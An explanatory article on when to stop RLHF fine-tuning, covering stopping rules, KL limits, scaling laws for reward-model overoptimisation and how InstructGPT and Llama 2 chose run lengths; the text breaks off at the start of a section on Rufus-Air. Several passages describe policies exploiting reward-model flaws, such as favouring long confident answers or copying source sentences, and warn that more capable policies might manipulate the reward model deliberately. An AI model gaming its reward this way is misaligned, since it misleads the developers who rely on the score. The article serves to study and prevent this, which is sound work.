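# When to stop RLHF fine-tuning: step limits, reward thresholds and helpfulness targets

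## What does it mean to stop an RLHF run?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one stage in the training of most chat models, trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements on pairs of responses, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the second model. This last step has no natural end, because more training usually raises the score a little further, so developers have to decide when to stop and which version of the model to keep.

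### The pipeline

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers start with a base model, which can only continue a text, and fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers (about 10,000 in the InstructGPT era). This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces a model that answers questions, and the rest of the recipe starts from that model.

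Next come the human comparisons. Annotators read a prompt with two or more responses and mark which response is better. From these choices developers train the *reward model*, a language model that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the response the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Add ten to every score and the loss stays the same, so a reward-model score has no natural zero and no maximum mark.

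Then the reinforcement learning starts. The language model being trained, now called the *policy*, writes responses to new prompts (31,000 in InstructGPT's case). The reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a *proxy reward* that stands in for *true quality*, which is whatever the developer wants. Lambert stresses that the two are at best correlated.

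Because the policy starts out as a capable model, developers also penalise it for moving away from its starting point. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

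$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The KL divergence is estimated by sampling responses from the current policy, calculating how much more probable each one is under the policy than under the starting model, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. For example, if only two responses are possible, and the starting model gives each a probability of 50% while the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. Practitioners call this number the *KL distance*, although it is not a distance in the mathematical sense, since swapping the two models gives 0.51.

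A run may still need a stopping rule even with a KL penalty. The penalized objective has an optimum, a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and in principle a run could continue until it got there. But that policy is the best according to the reward model's scoring, and if $\beta$ is small it can be far from the starting model. The choice of $\beta$ and the choice of when to stop both limit how far the policy moves from the starting model. In Lambert's walkthrough, the reinforcement learning finishes once "performance has saturated", but the measure of performance is left open.

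### Steps, batches, episodes, epochs

Stopping rules use several units that are easy to confuse. An *episode* in RLHF is one prompt plus one response. The whole response counts as a single action, whereas an episode in a game or a robotics task is a long chain of actions. A *batch* is the set of episodes that the policy generates and the reward model scores before the weights change. An *update step* is one change to the policy's weights, made from one batch. An *epoch* is one pass through the full set of prompts.

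This example uses 32,000 prompts, close to InstructGPT's number, and an invented batch size of 500 prompts with one response each. An epoch is then 32,000 episodes, or 64 batches with one update step each. A limit of 200 update steps ends the run after 100,000 episodes, a little over three epochs.

Two common settings change these counts. If the policy writes four responses to every prompt, the number of episodes quadruples while steps and epochs stay the same. Many implementations also take several gradient steps on each batch before generating a new one; Lambert gives two to four as typical. With four, the weights change 256 times per epoch, so the same limit of 200 weight changes ends the run after 50 batches, when the policy has seen less than four fifths of the prompts. If two teams both report "200 steps" but one counts batches and the other counts weight changes, the first may have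 trained on four times as much data.

### Halting a run and choosing a checkpoint

People use "stopping" to mean either deciding when to halt the computation or deciding which *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the policy at a given step, becomes the finished model. These decisions are separate, so a developer can halt a run at step 1,000 and still ship the checkpoint from step 600.

The distinction is older than RLHF. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a 1998 study of small neural networks, plots the error of a real training run on held-out examples. The curve has 16 local dips before the network starts to deteriorate badly at about epoch 400, and its lowest point is at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 and then going back to the weights from epoch 205 would have given an error 1.1% lower than stopping just after the first deep dip, at epoch 45, but would have taken about seven times as much training.

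Stopping a run too late wastes computing time, but the better checkpoint still exists if somebody saved it. If the run stops too early, the team never gets the better checkpoint unless it resumes the run. One example of resuming comes from training with automatically checkable rewards (maths answers, program tests) rather than human preferences. The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 Think 32B model after final reinforcement-learning runs of about five days. According to Lambert, it then continued the best run for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

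Choosing a checkpoint also requires a measure, and the proxy reward is a poor one. As long as the proxy reward keeps rising, the latest checkpoint has the highest reward, so choosing a checkpoint by reward is the same as choosing when to halt.

### The rules

In what follows, $t$ is the number of update steps so far and $R(t)$ is the average proxy reward at step $t$. Six stopping rules cover most of what developers do.

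- *Step cap*: halt at $t = T$, where the developer fixes $T$ before the run.
- *Reward threshold*: halt at the first $t$ with $R(t) \ge c$. In a variant, training continues but holds the reward near $c$ instead of letting it climb.
- *Target property*: halt when some property measured outside the training reward reaches a set value, $H(t) \ge h$. A common example is the helpfulness win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer the policy's response to that of a fixed comparison model. Developers may add *guardrail metrics*, measures that they are not trying to improve but that must not fall below a set level.
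- *Plateau*: halt when $n$ evaluations in a row have produced no new best value of whatever the developer is monitoring.
- *Decline with patience*: halt when the monitored measure has got worse $s$ times in a row, or has dropped by more than a set percentage from its best value. The number of bad or fruitless evaluations that a developer tolerates, $s$ here and $n$ in the plateau rule, is the *patience*. It exists because a single bad evaluation may be noise.
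- *KL limit*: halt when $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \ge d$. The penalty in the training objective makes distance from the starting model costly, whereas this rule puts a hard edge on it.

*Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2026) draws the main distinction that applies here, between a fixed endpoint, set before a simulation begins, and *sequential* rules, which use incoming observations to determine when to stop. The step cap is a fixed endpoint, and the other five rules are sequential. A sequential rule can adapt to the run, unlike a cap, but it is only as good as the measurement it relies on. It may also never trigger, which is why a cap is often used as a backstop.

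### Where the rules come from

The plateau and decline rules come from *early stopping* in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known right answers. The textbook version, as Prechelt describes it, splits the data into a training set and a validation set, trains the network only on the training set, and measures the error on the validation set every few epochs. It stops training as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check, and keeps the weights from that previous check.

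Real validation curves are too bumpy for this, as the run with 16 dips makes plain, so he compared less jumpy criteria. One halts when the *generalisation loss*

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right)$$

exceeds a set value, $E_{va}(t)$ being the current validation error and $E_{opt}(t)$ the lowest so far. Another divides this loss by a measure of how fast the training error is still falling, on the theory that a network which is still learning quickly will often repair the damage. A third ignores the size of the loss and halts once the validation error has risen over $s$ successive five-epoch strips. None of them is certain ever to fire, so Prechelt added two backstops, a minimum rate of progress and a cap of 3,000 epochs. Whichever criterion ends the run, the result is the set of weights with the lowest validation error.

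Over 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, the slower criteria improved results by about 4% on average but required about four times as much training time. Even the slowest failed to find the best available result in roughly one run in five. A software library documented on JuliaHub still includes the progress-adjusted criterion under Prechelt's name, along with a simple patience rule that counts checks since the best value.

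The reward threshold comes instead from games and simulated control problems. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced a collection of these tasks with a common interface and public scoreboards, and many of the tasks had a score at which they counted as solved. In CartPole, the policy earns one point for each time step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart. *Unentangled quantum reinforcement learning agents in the OpenAI Gym* (2022) gives the CartPole threshold as an average of 195 points over 100 consecutive trials in the first version and 475 in the second. Acrobot, another standard task, has no such threshold. Gymnasium's *Make and register*, part of the documentation for Gym's successor, still lists a `reward_threshold` field for each task. It also lists `max_episode_steps`, which limits the length of a single episode rather than the length of training.

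Stable-Baselines3's *Callbacks*, a manual page for a widely used reinforcement-learning library, documents functions that implement these ideas. One function stops training when the average reward in a separate evaluation reaches a threshold, "i.e., when the model is good enough". Others stop it after a maximum number of episodes, or after too many evaluations without a new best. Separate functions save periodic checkpoints and the best model so far, so stopping a run is separate from choosing a model. In this library, "timesteps" are actions taken in the simulated environment, not update steps.

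A threshold of this sort works because someone understands the reward scale. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shows the reasoning for Pendulum, a task with no official threshold. A perfect performance scores zero and an episode lasts 200 timesteps, so allowing an average loss of one point per timestep gives a threshold of −200. For a simulated walking robot, whose reward for speed has no upper bound, the same paper sets the threshold at 1,500, with a warning to treat the figure with caution. Setting a threshold for a reward model's score is harder still, because the score also has no upper bound and doesn't measure a physical quantity such as speed.

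### Why the supervised recipe does not carry over

During an RLHF run, the reward model's score for the policy's responses to held-out prompts may never fall, even after true quality has peaked and begun to decline. The natural way to apply Prechelt's procedure to RLHF is to halt when that score falls, so the procedure may never stop the run.

In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert distinguishes overfitting from *overoptimisation*. A network that overfits has memorised its training examples. The gap between its training and validation error exposes the problem because both measure the same task on different data. In overoptimisation, the policy does get better at earning the reward model's score, "including on validation set", but the score no longer matches what users want. Suppose the policy has learned that long, confident answers score well whether or not they help. This behaviour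 will generalise to prompts it has never seen, and the reward model will score those answers highly too, even when they don't help users.

More patience does not fix this, because there is no decline to trigger a stop. Prechelt's progress-adjusted criterion could even do harm if it used the proxy reward to measure progress. It postpones stopping while progress is fast, and in RLHF a fast rise in the proxy reward may come from the policy exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

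The stopping procedure can still work if it uses a different measurement. Lambert recounts that in 2022, Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the policy and the other to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. A check like this can catch a policy that exploits the quirks of one reward model. It is much weaker against errors that both models share, and two models trained on halves of the same dataset will share many. If the annotators favoured long answers, for example, both models learned to favour them too. Fresh human judgement would not depend on either model, but it is too expensive to collect continually during a run.

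## Why does more training eventually make the model worse, and how far is too far?

A reward model learns from annotators' comparisons of responses, and its scores can be badly wrong for the kinds of responses those comparisons rarely cover. Training moves the policy towards responses whose scores are too high, because it reinforces high-scoring responses whether or not the scores are accurate.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a minimal example with three possible answers. The first has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. Annotators compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the usual logistic model of noisy human choices, that single comparison has a 27% chance of favoring the third answer. If it does, the reward model can always lower its training loss by raising the third answer's score further, so a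 fully fitted reward model scores the third answer infinitely far above the first. A policy trained hard enough against this reward model ends up giving only the third answer, even though its true reward is 0.

Quality can still rise before it falls. Take an invented example with finite scores. The starting model gives a good answer A 49.5% of the time, a bad answer B 49.5% of the time and a bad, rare answer C 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 3, so only C's score is badly wrong. The table shows the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with probabilities proportional to the starting ones times $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, for weaker and weaker penalties:

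| Penalty strength $\beta$ | KL distance | Average proxy reward | Share of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.53 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 66% |
| 1/2 | 1.75 | 1.93 | 45% |
| 1/3 | 3.78 | 2.77 | 11% |

The proxy reward rises throughout training. Early on, the policy mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement, and C is too rare to matter. But C's probability grows fastest, and C eventually replaces A as well.

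### Measuring the curve

The toy example doesn't show when true quality starts to fall in a real run. Finding out means judging it repeatedly during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced costly human judges with a large reward model.

They worked in the InstructGPT setting, used its 6-billion-parameter reward model as the *gold* model, and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold score as the winner. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which InstructGPT also used). They switched off the KL penalty and tracked the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved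 away from its starting point.

They also tried *best-of-n* sampling, which changes no weights. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score.

With both methods the gold score first rose and later fell. The team fitted the gold score $R$ as a function of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, the square root of the KL distance:

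$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The starting policy has $R = 0$, and one unit of $R$ is one standard deviation of the gold score. Each of the two methods has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Here $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, not the strength of the KL penalty.

The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve follows from one derivative:

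$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

At that point $\alpha - \beta \log d^*$ equals $\beta$, so the peak height is $R^* = \beta d^*$. The second derivative, $-\beta/d$, is negative, so this point is a maximum.

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which are illustrative values and not from the paper, the gold score peaks at about 0.74. This happens at $d^* = e^2 \approx 7.4$, a KL distance of about 55 nats (the unit when KL is computed with natural logarithms). Beyond the peak, the gold score falls slowly at first. It returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta} \approx 20$, or about 400 nats, where the policy is no better than the starting model by the gold score, however high its proxy reward. With no KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of update steps. Since $d$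 therefore grows roughly in proportion to steps, the same curve also shows how much gold score is lost by stopping a given number of steps early or late.

The best KL distance is very sensitive to $\beta$. It rises from 55 nats to about 245 if $\beta$ falls from 0.10 to 0.08, and drops to about 20 if $\beta$ rises to 0.12. Knowing $\beta$ to within 20% therefore still leaves a more than tenfold range of possible stopping distances. The formula explains the shape of the curve well, but it is a poor way to choose a stopping distance in advance unless someone has measured the coefficients for that particular reward model.

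The best-of-n law has passed a harder test than the reinforcement-learning law. The team chose its form after seeing data only up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the result at $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). They chose the reinforcement-learning form after seeing all the data, then checked that a fit to the early part of the curve extended to the later part. They also concede that this formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

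### Why the curve turns down

Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use a taxonomy that splits the law into several effects, and their explanation relies mainly on two of them.

One effect comes from random noise. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus a random error, choosing responses with high proxy scores partly selects for errors that happen to be positive. The gold score then rises less than the proxy score, though under mild conditions it still rises. Gao and colleagues interpret $\alpha$, the initial slope, as reflecting this effect.

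They attribute the downturn mainly to a different cause, which is that the policy leaves the region where the proxy is valid. For example, a preference for long answers may be right throughout the reward model's training data but wrong for the even longer answers the policy later writes. The team had seen policies do this in other InstructGPT experiments. They interpret $\beta$ as reflecting this effect. Answer C in the table above is an example, since it was so rare at the start that its wrong score did no harm.

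Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out two further problems. The policies were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the researchers warn that the trends might not hold for policies that are. The gold labels were also correct by construction, whereas human labels can differ from what people actually want.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models move the peak further out and higher. In the reinforcement-learning fits, Gao and colleagues could hold $\alpha$ constant across all reward model sizes, while $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. A smaller $\beta$ with the same $\alpha$ raises both $d^*$ and $R^*$ in the peak formula.

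More comparison data also helps, though the trend is less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Training a proxy for four passes over the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Larger proxies needed about as much data as small ones to improve clearly on chance, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so the 2,000 threshold may be specific to this setup.

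Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy also moved a smaller KL distance in a given number of steps. The comparison included only two policy sizes, so the result is suggestive at best.

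A developer can also replace the reward model during the run. Gao and colleagues work out what would happen if a team split the journey into $k$ equal stretches and trained a fresh reward model at the start of each one. Each stretch covers a distance $d/k$, and adding up the gains gives

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k),$$

an extra $\beta d \log k$ over a single run of the same length. With the illustrative numbers, four stretches would take the gold score at $d = 7.4$ from 0.74 to about 1.76. That looks too good, and it probably is. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same for every new reward model and that the law still holds over short distances, and the team tested neither assumption.

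Human judgements give some support for the direction of the effect, though. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained two policies to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers kept comparing new outputs from the first policy as it trained, while the second learned only from comparisons of the original model's outputs. Labellers preferred the first policy 71% of the time. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful style, the fresh labels made no difference.

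### Human judges

The gold model in these experiments comes from the same family as the proxies, so they may share mistakes that a person would notice. It therefore matters whether the curve also appears with human judges.

Too much training also makes the model worse when people are the judges. In 2020 an OpenAI team trained a set of policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model but varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries written by people. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and at the far end the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This evidence is coarser than the synthetic curves, since it covers a single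 task and compares separate runs rather than checkpoints of one run. But people judged the summaries, so the downturn can't be an artefact of using a model as the judge.

Human ratings can also be misleading. In the 2019 summarisation work, labellers preferred the trained policies' summaries even to human-written reference summaries, although the policies had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. They call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose labels trained it. That group's ratings could keep rising with further training after the quality the developer cares about has peaked.

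### The same curve without a reward model

Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, by making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. More training may still make the model worse, even though there is no fixed scorer for the policy to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization persists in direct alignment methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data, using three of these methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven KL penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset. Win rates rose with KL distance and then fell under all three methods, though the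 largest model showed little or no decline under IPO. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best result within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse.

Gao's formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance, but a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as Gao's formula. The win rates clearly rise and then fall, but the data don't establish which equation describes the curve.

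Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses that the preference data doesn't cover. Suppose a dataset contains two contradictory judgements, one preferring response 1 to response 2 and the other the reverse, and none about response 3. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever responses 1 and 2 are equally probable. A policy that gives each of them 50% meets this condition, but so does a policy that puts almost all its probability on response 3 and splits the rest equally between the other two. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so probability can shift to unjudged text without raising the training loss. Within a given model size, they found no clear relation between the win rate and either the loss or the model's accuracy at predicting preferences.

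The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion one held up better. In DPO the policy also serves as an implicit reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and larger reward models peaked later in Gao's experiments too. That would explain why this result seems to conflict with Gao's finding on policy size.

### How much distance the data can support

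Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ human comparisons and a KL budget $K$, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

Improvement is limited by how much information the data contains or by how far the policy is allowed to move, whichever is smaller. Once the policy has used the information in the data, more training doesn't help. Adding data helps only if the policy can move far enough to use it.

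They prove this in a simplified world. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random share $p$ of the pool relevant. The starting policy picks among the relevant responses without knowing anything about their rewards, and the trained policy may use the $M$ comparisons. In this world no policy can gain more than

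$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ reflects that a policy can beat the starting policy's average only by concentrating on good responses, which moves it away from the start. Picking the best of $N$ random responses moves it roughly $\log N$ nats, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, so moving $K$ nats this way gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The proof covers every policy, not just best-of-$N$ selection. It uses a standard inequality to show that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This sum is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

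The part with $M$ comes from counting the responses in the data. Each comparison involves two responses, so $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$. The data contain no information about any other response, and choosing one yields the average reward. Only about $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. So even a policy with no limit on KL distance is choosing the best of roughly $2pM$ candidates, and its gain can't exceed about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$.

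To test whether their upper bound is far too generous, Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that nearly reaches it. They choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and use the $M$ comparisons to cover every pair, which reveals the complete ranking. The policy then draws a random subset of the relevant responses, as large as its KL budget allows, and picks the top-ranked one. When both the data and the budget are large, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound. The result also holds when annotators choose noisily.

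The practical advice is to set $K$ near $\log(pM)$. If $p$ were 1, 100,000 comparisons would support about 11.5 nats, and a million would support 13.8. Ten times the data supports only 2.3 more nats and raises the achievable gain by about 10%. With $p$ at 1%, the budget for 100,000 comparisons drops to 6.9 nats. A developer can't look up $p$, because it stands for how well judgements about one prompt carry over to others.

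The theorem also limits the gain but does not imply a decline. In the construction that nearly reaches the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, and optimising it harder does no damage on average. Real reward models are worse estimates, and their errors cause the decline. So $\log(pM)$ is best read as the point past which extra distance can bring little benefit and may do harm.

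The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. For each amount of data, the team recorded the highest gold score that any amount of optimisation achieved on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. When the labels were noisy, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the larger proxies, statistical tests on noise-free labels favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. Peaks certainly grow very slowly with data, but ten points per fit are weak evidence for the exact form.

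The bell-curve assumption is only roughly true. In the four prompts that the team examined closely, the gold scores were skewed, but the law still fitted the averaged results. A more serious limitation for deciding when to stop an RLHF run is that the team didn't train a policy. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted stored responses to imitate the ideal result of penalised training. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

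### KL distance as a stopping limit

All these curves have KL distance on the horizontal axis, which makes it a natural quantity to stop on. Calculating it during a run takes little compute and doesn't require a judge. Some teams set a fixed ceiling. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which trained a model to write in several styles at once, discarded every run that ended with a KL distance above 20, because the researchers had found that such runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

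Twenty nats is not a general safety limit. A response's KL distance is the sum of the contributions of its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), so longer responses accumulate more. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in some small-scale experiments with 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. Spread over a 500-token answer, the same 8 nats would be a very slight change. A ceiling copied from another project therefore makes sense only if the response length and reward model quality are similar.

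The usual alternative is to keep the KL penalty in the training objective to limit how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues tested this by repeating their runs with penalties of various strengths. At a given KL distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so its effect on the gold score resembled stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold, so the team left it out of all their other experiments.

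They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update, which slows its movement away from the starting model even when the explicit penalty is zero. The finding gives good reason to doubt that a KL penalty does more than stopping at the right time, but it doesn't prove that penalties are pointless in every setup. A penalty also has the practical advantage that nobody has to halt the run at the right moment.

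A constant penalty does not fix the distance, however. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL distances. Their remedy was to choose a target distance and adjust the penalty after every batch:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

$\beta_t$ is the strength of the penalty, and $e_t$ is the relative error, which is the current KL distance minus the target, divided by the target. Errors beyond 0.2 in either direction count as 0.2 in that direction. If the target is 8 nats and the policy has reached 12, the relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, and the penalty grows by 2%. If the policy stays that far above the target, the penalty doubles after about 35 batches and pulls the policy back. When the distance is below the target, the penalty shrinks and the policy can move more freely. As the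 RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out, runs with different seeds then end up on the same KL budget, which makes them comparable.

The controller keeps the policy near a target distance but never ends the run. If Gao's result carries over, further training at that distance may keep raising the proxy reward without improving true quality, so the developer still needs a rule for stopping. The adjustment can also go wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports PPO experiments in which the reward began to drop midway through a run with an adaptive penalty, because the policy had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty outweighed the reward in the objective. Someone watching only the reward curve could easily mistake such a drop for a sign that the policy had reached its limit.

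PPO software often has another KL setting, `target_kl`, which its documentation describes as "early stopping". It ends the updates on one batch, not the whole training run. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page in its Spinning Up teaching materials, explains that the program takes up to 80 gradient steps on each batch but stops early if the new policy moves too far from the one that generated the batch (the threshold is usually 0.01 or 0.05). The program then collects a new batch and continues. Because the comparison is always with the most recent policy, the setting doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model. If every update moved the policy by 0.01 nats per response in the same direction, $d$ would grow by 0.1 each time, and the policy would pass the illustrative peak at 55 nats after 74 updates.

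KL distance also can't be used to compare training methods. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses is extreme selection, yet it uses only 10 nats, because the KL distance of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Gao and colleagues explain that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL distance without affecting either score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add almost no KL distance. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached the higher peak.

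This also limits how a developer can use the figure of $\log(pM)$. The figure is based on methods that use KL distance sparingly, so a PPO run that stopped at 11.5 nats because it had 100,000 comparisons might end well before its peak. The limit probably still grows slowly with the number of comparisons for other methods. A team that has found a good stopping distance for its own method and then collects twice as many comparisons has reason to extend the limit a little, but not to double it.

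## How do developers decide in practice?

Most developers who describe their runs either set the length in advance or trained until the compute budget ran out. They then picked a checkpoint by its score on held-out prompts or on a public benchmark. Few explain their choice of length, and several scored the held-out prompts with the same reward model used in training.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2

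OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a fixed step limit. OpenAI trained every policy for 256,000 episodes, in 500 batches of 512. It split each batch into eight parts and took one gradient step on each, for a total of 4,000 steps. Training used each of the 31,000 prompts about eight times. OpenAI's description of the training gives no reason for choosing 256,000 episodes.

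The step cap was the same for the InstructGPT policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies move more slowly, so the same number of steps may have left the three models at different points on their quality curves.

Besides the cap, OpenAI used a KL penalty. When early runs made the policies worse at public language tests such as reading comprehension, it also mixed training on ordinary text into the reinforcement learning.

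OpenAI trained its supervised models for 16 epochs and picked the final ones by their reward-model score on validation prompts. It didn't rely on validation loss because, although that showed overfitting after the first epoch, further epochs kept improving both the reward-model score and human ratings. The reward-model score was a reasonable measure because supervised training, unlike reinforcement learning, doesn't optimise it.

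In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports training its policies with PPO for between 200 and 400 iterations, each with one batch of 512 episodes, and using "evaluations on held-out prompts for early stopping". An iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so 400 iterations took about 18 hours longer than 200. Meta does not say what it measured on the held-out prompts, how often it measured it, or how long it let training continue without improvement. If it measured the reward model's own score, that score might never have fallen.

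Meta produced five successive versions of its model, collecting new human comparisons along the way and training new reward models on them. To choose among candidates for each version, it first compared their scores from the latest reward models, which was cheap and fast. It later had people evaluate the major versions.

Meta knew that this exposed it to Goodhart's law, so it added checks. Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and their ratings agreed well with the reward models' scores. Meta also scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on open-source preference data, and saw no divergence between this score and human preferences. In the next round of annotation, it sampled responses from both the new model and the previous one, so annotators also compared the two versions as part of their ordinary work. Meta suspects that regularly updating its reward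 models helped to prevent a divergence. That fits Gao and colleagues' calculation that fresh reward models let a policy move further from its starting point before quality falls, though Meta did not test what would happen without the updates.

Llama 2's win rate over ChatGPT depended on the judge. It was higher with Meta's own reward models as judges than with GPT-4, although the latest version won more than 60% with GPT-4 too. In the human evaluation, which used different prompts, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. A developer who stopped training at a target win rate would have stopped at a different point with each of these judges.

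An average score can also hide a decline in a specific skill. By reading outputs, the team found that the third version was worse than the earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. It had been trained only on the best responses sampled from the second version. For later versions, Meta added the best responses from all earlier versions, and it reports that this fixed the problem.

### Rufus-Air, stage by stage

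Recipes for newer models are often less detailed than these. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) complain that even developers of models with downloadable weights report their recipes "thinly", and that the details another team would need are the least disclosed. They describe eight consecutive training stages at Amazon, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. Only the last stage is RLHF in the sense of training against a learned preference score. The earlier ones are useful comparisons because the same team stopped them in quite different ways.

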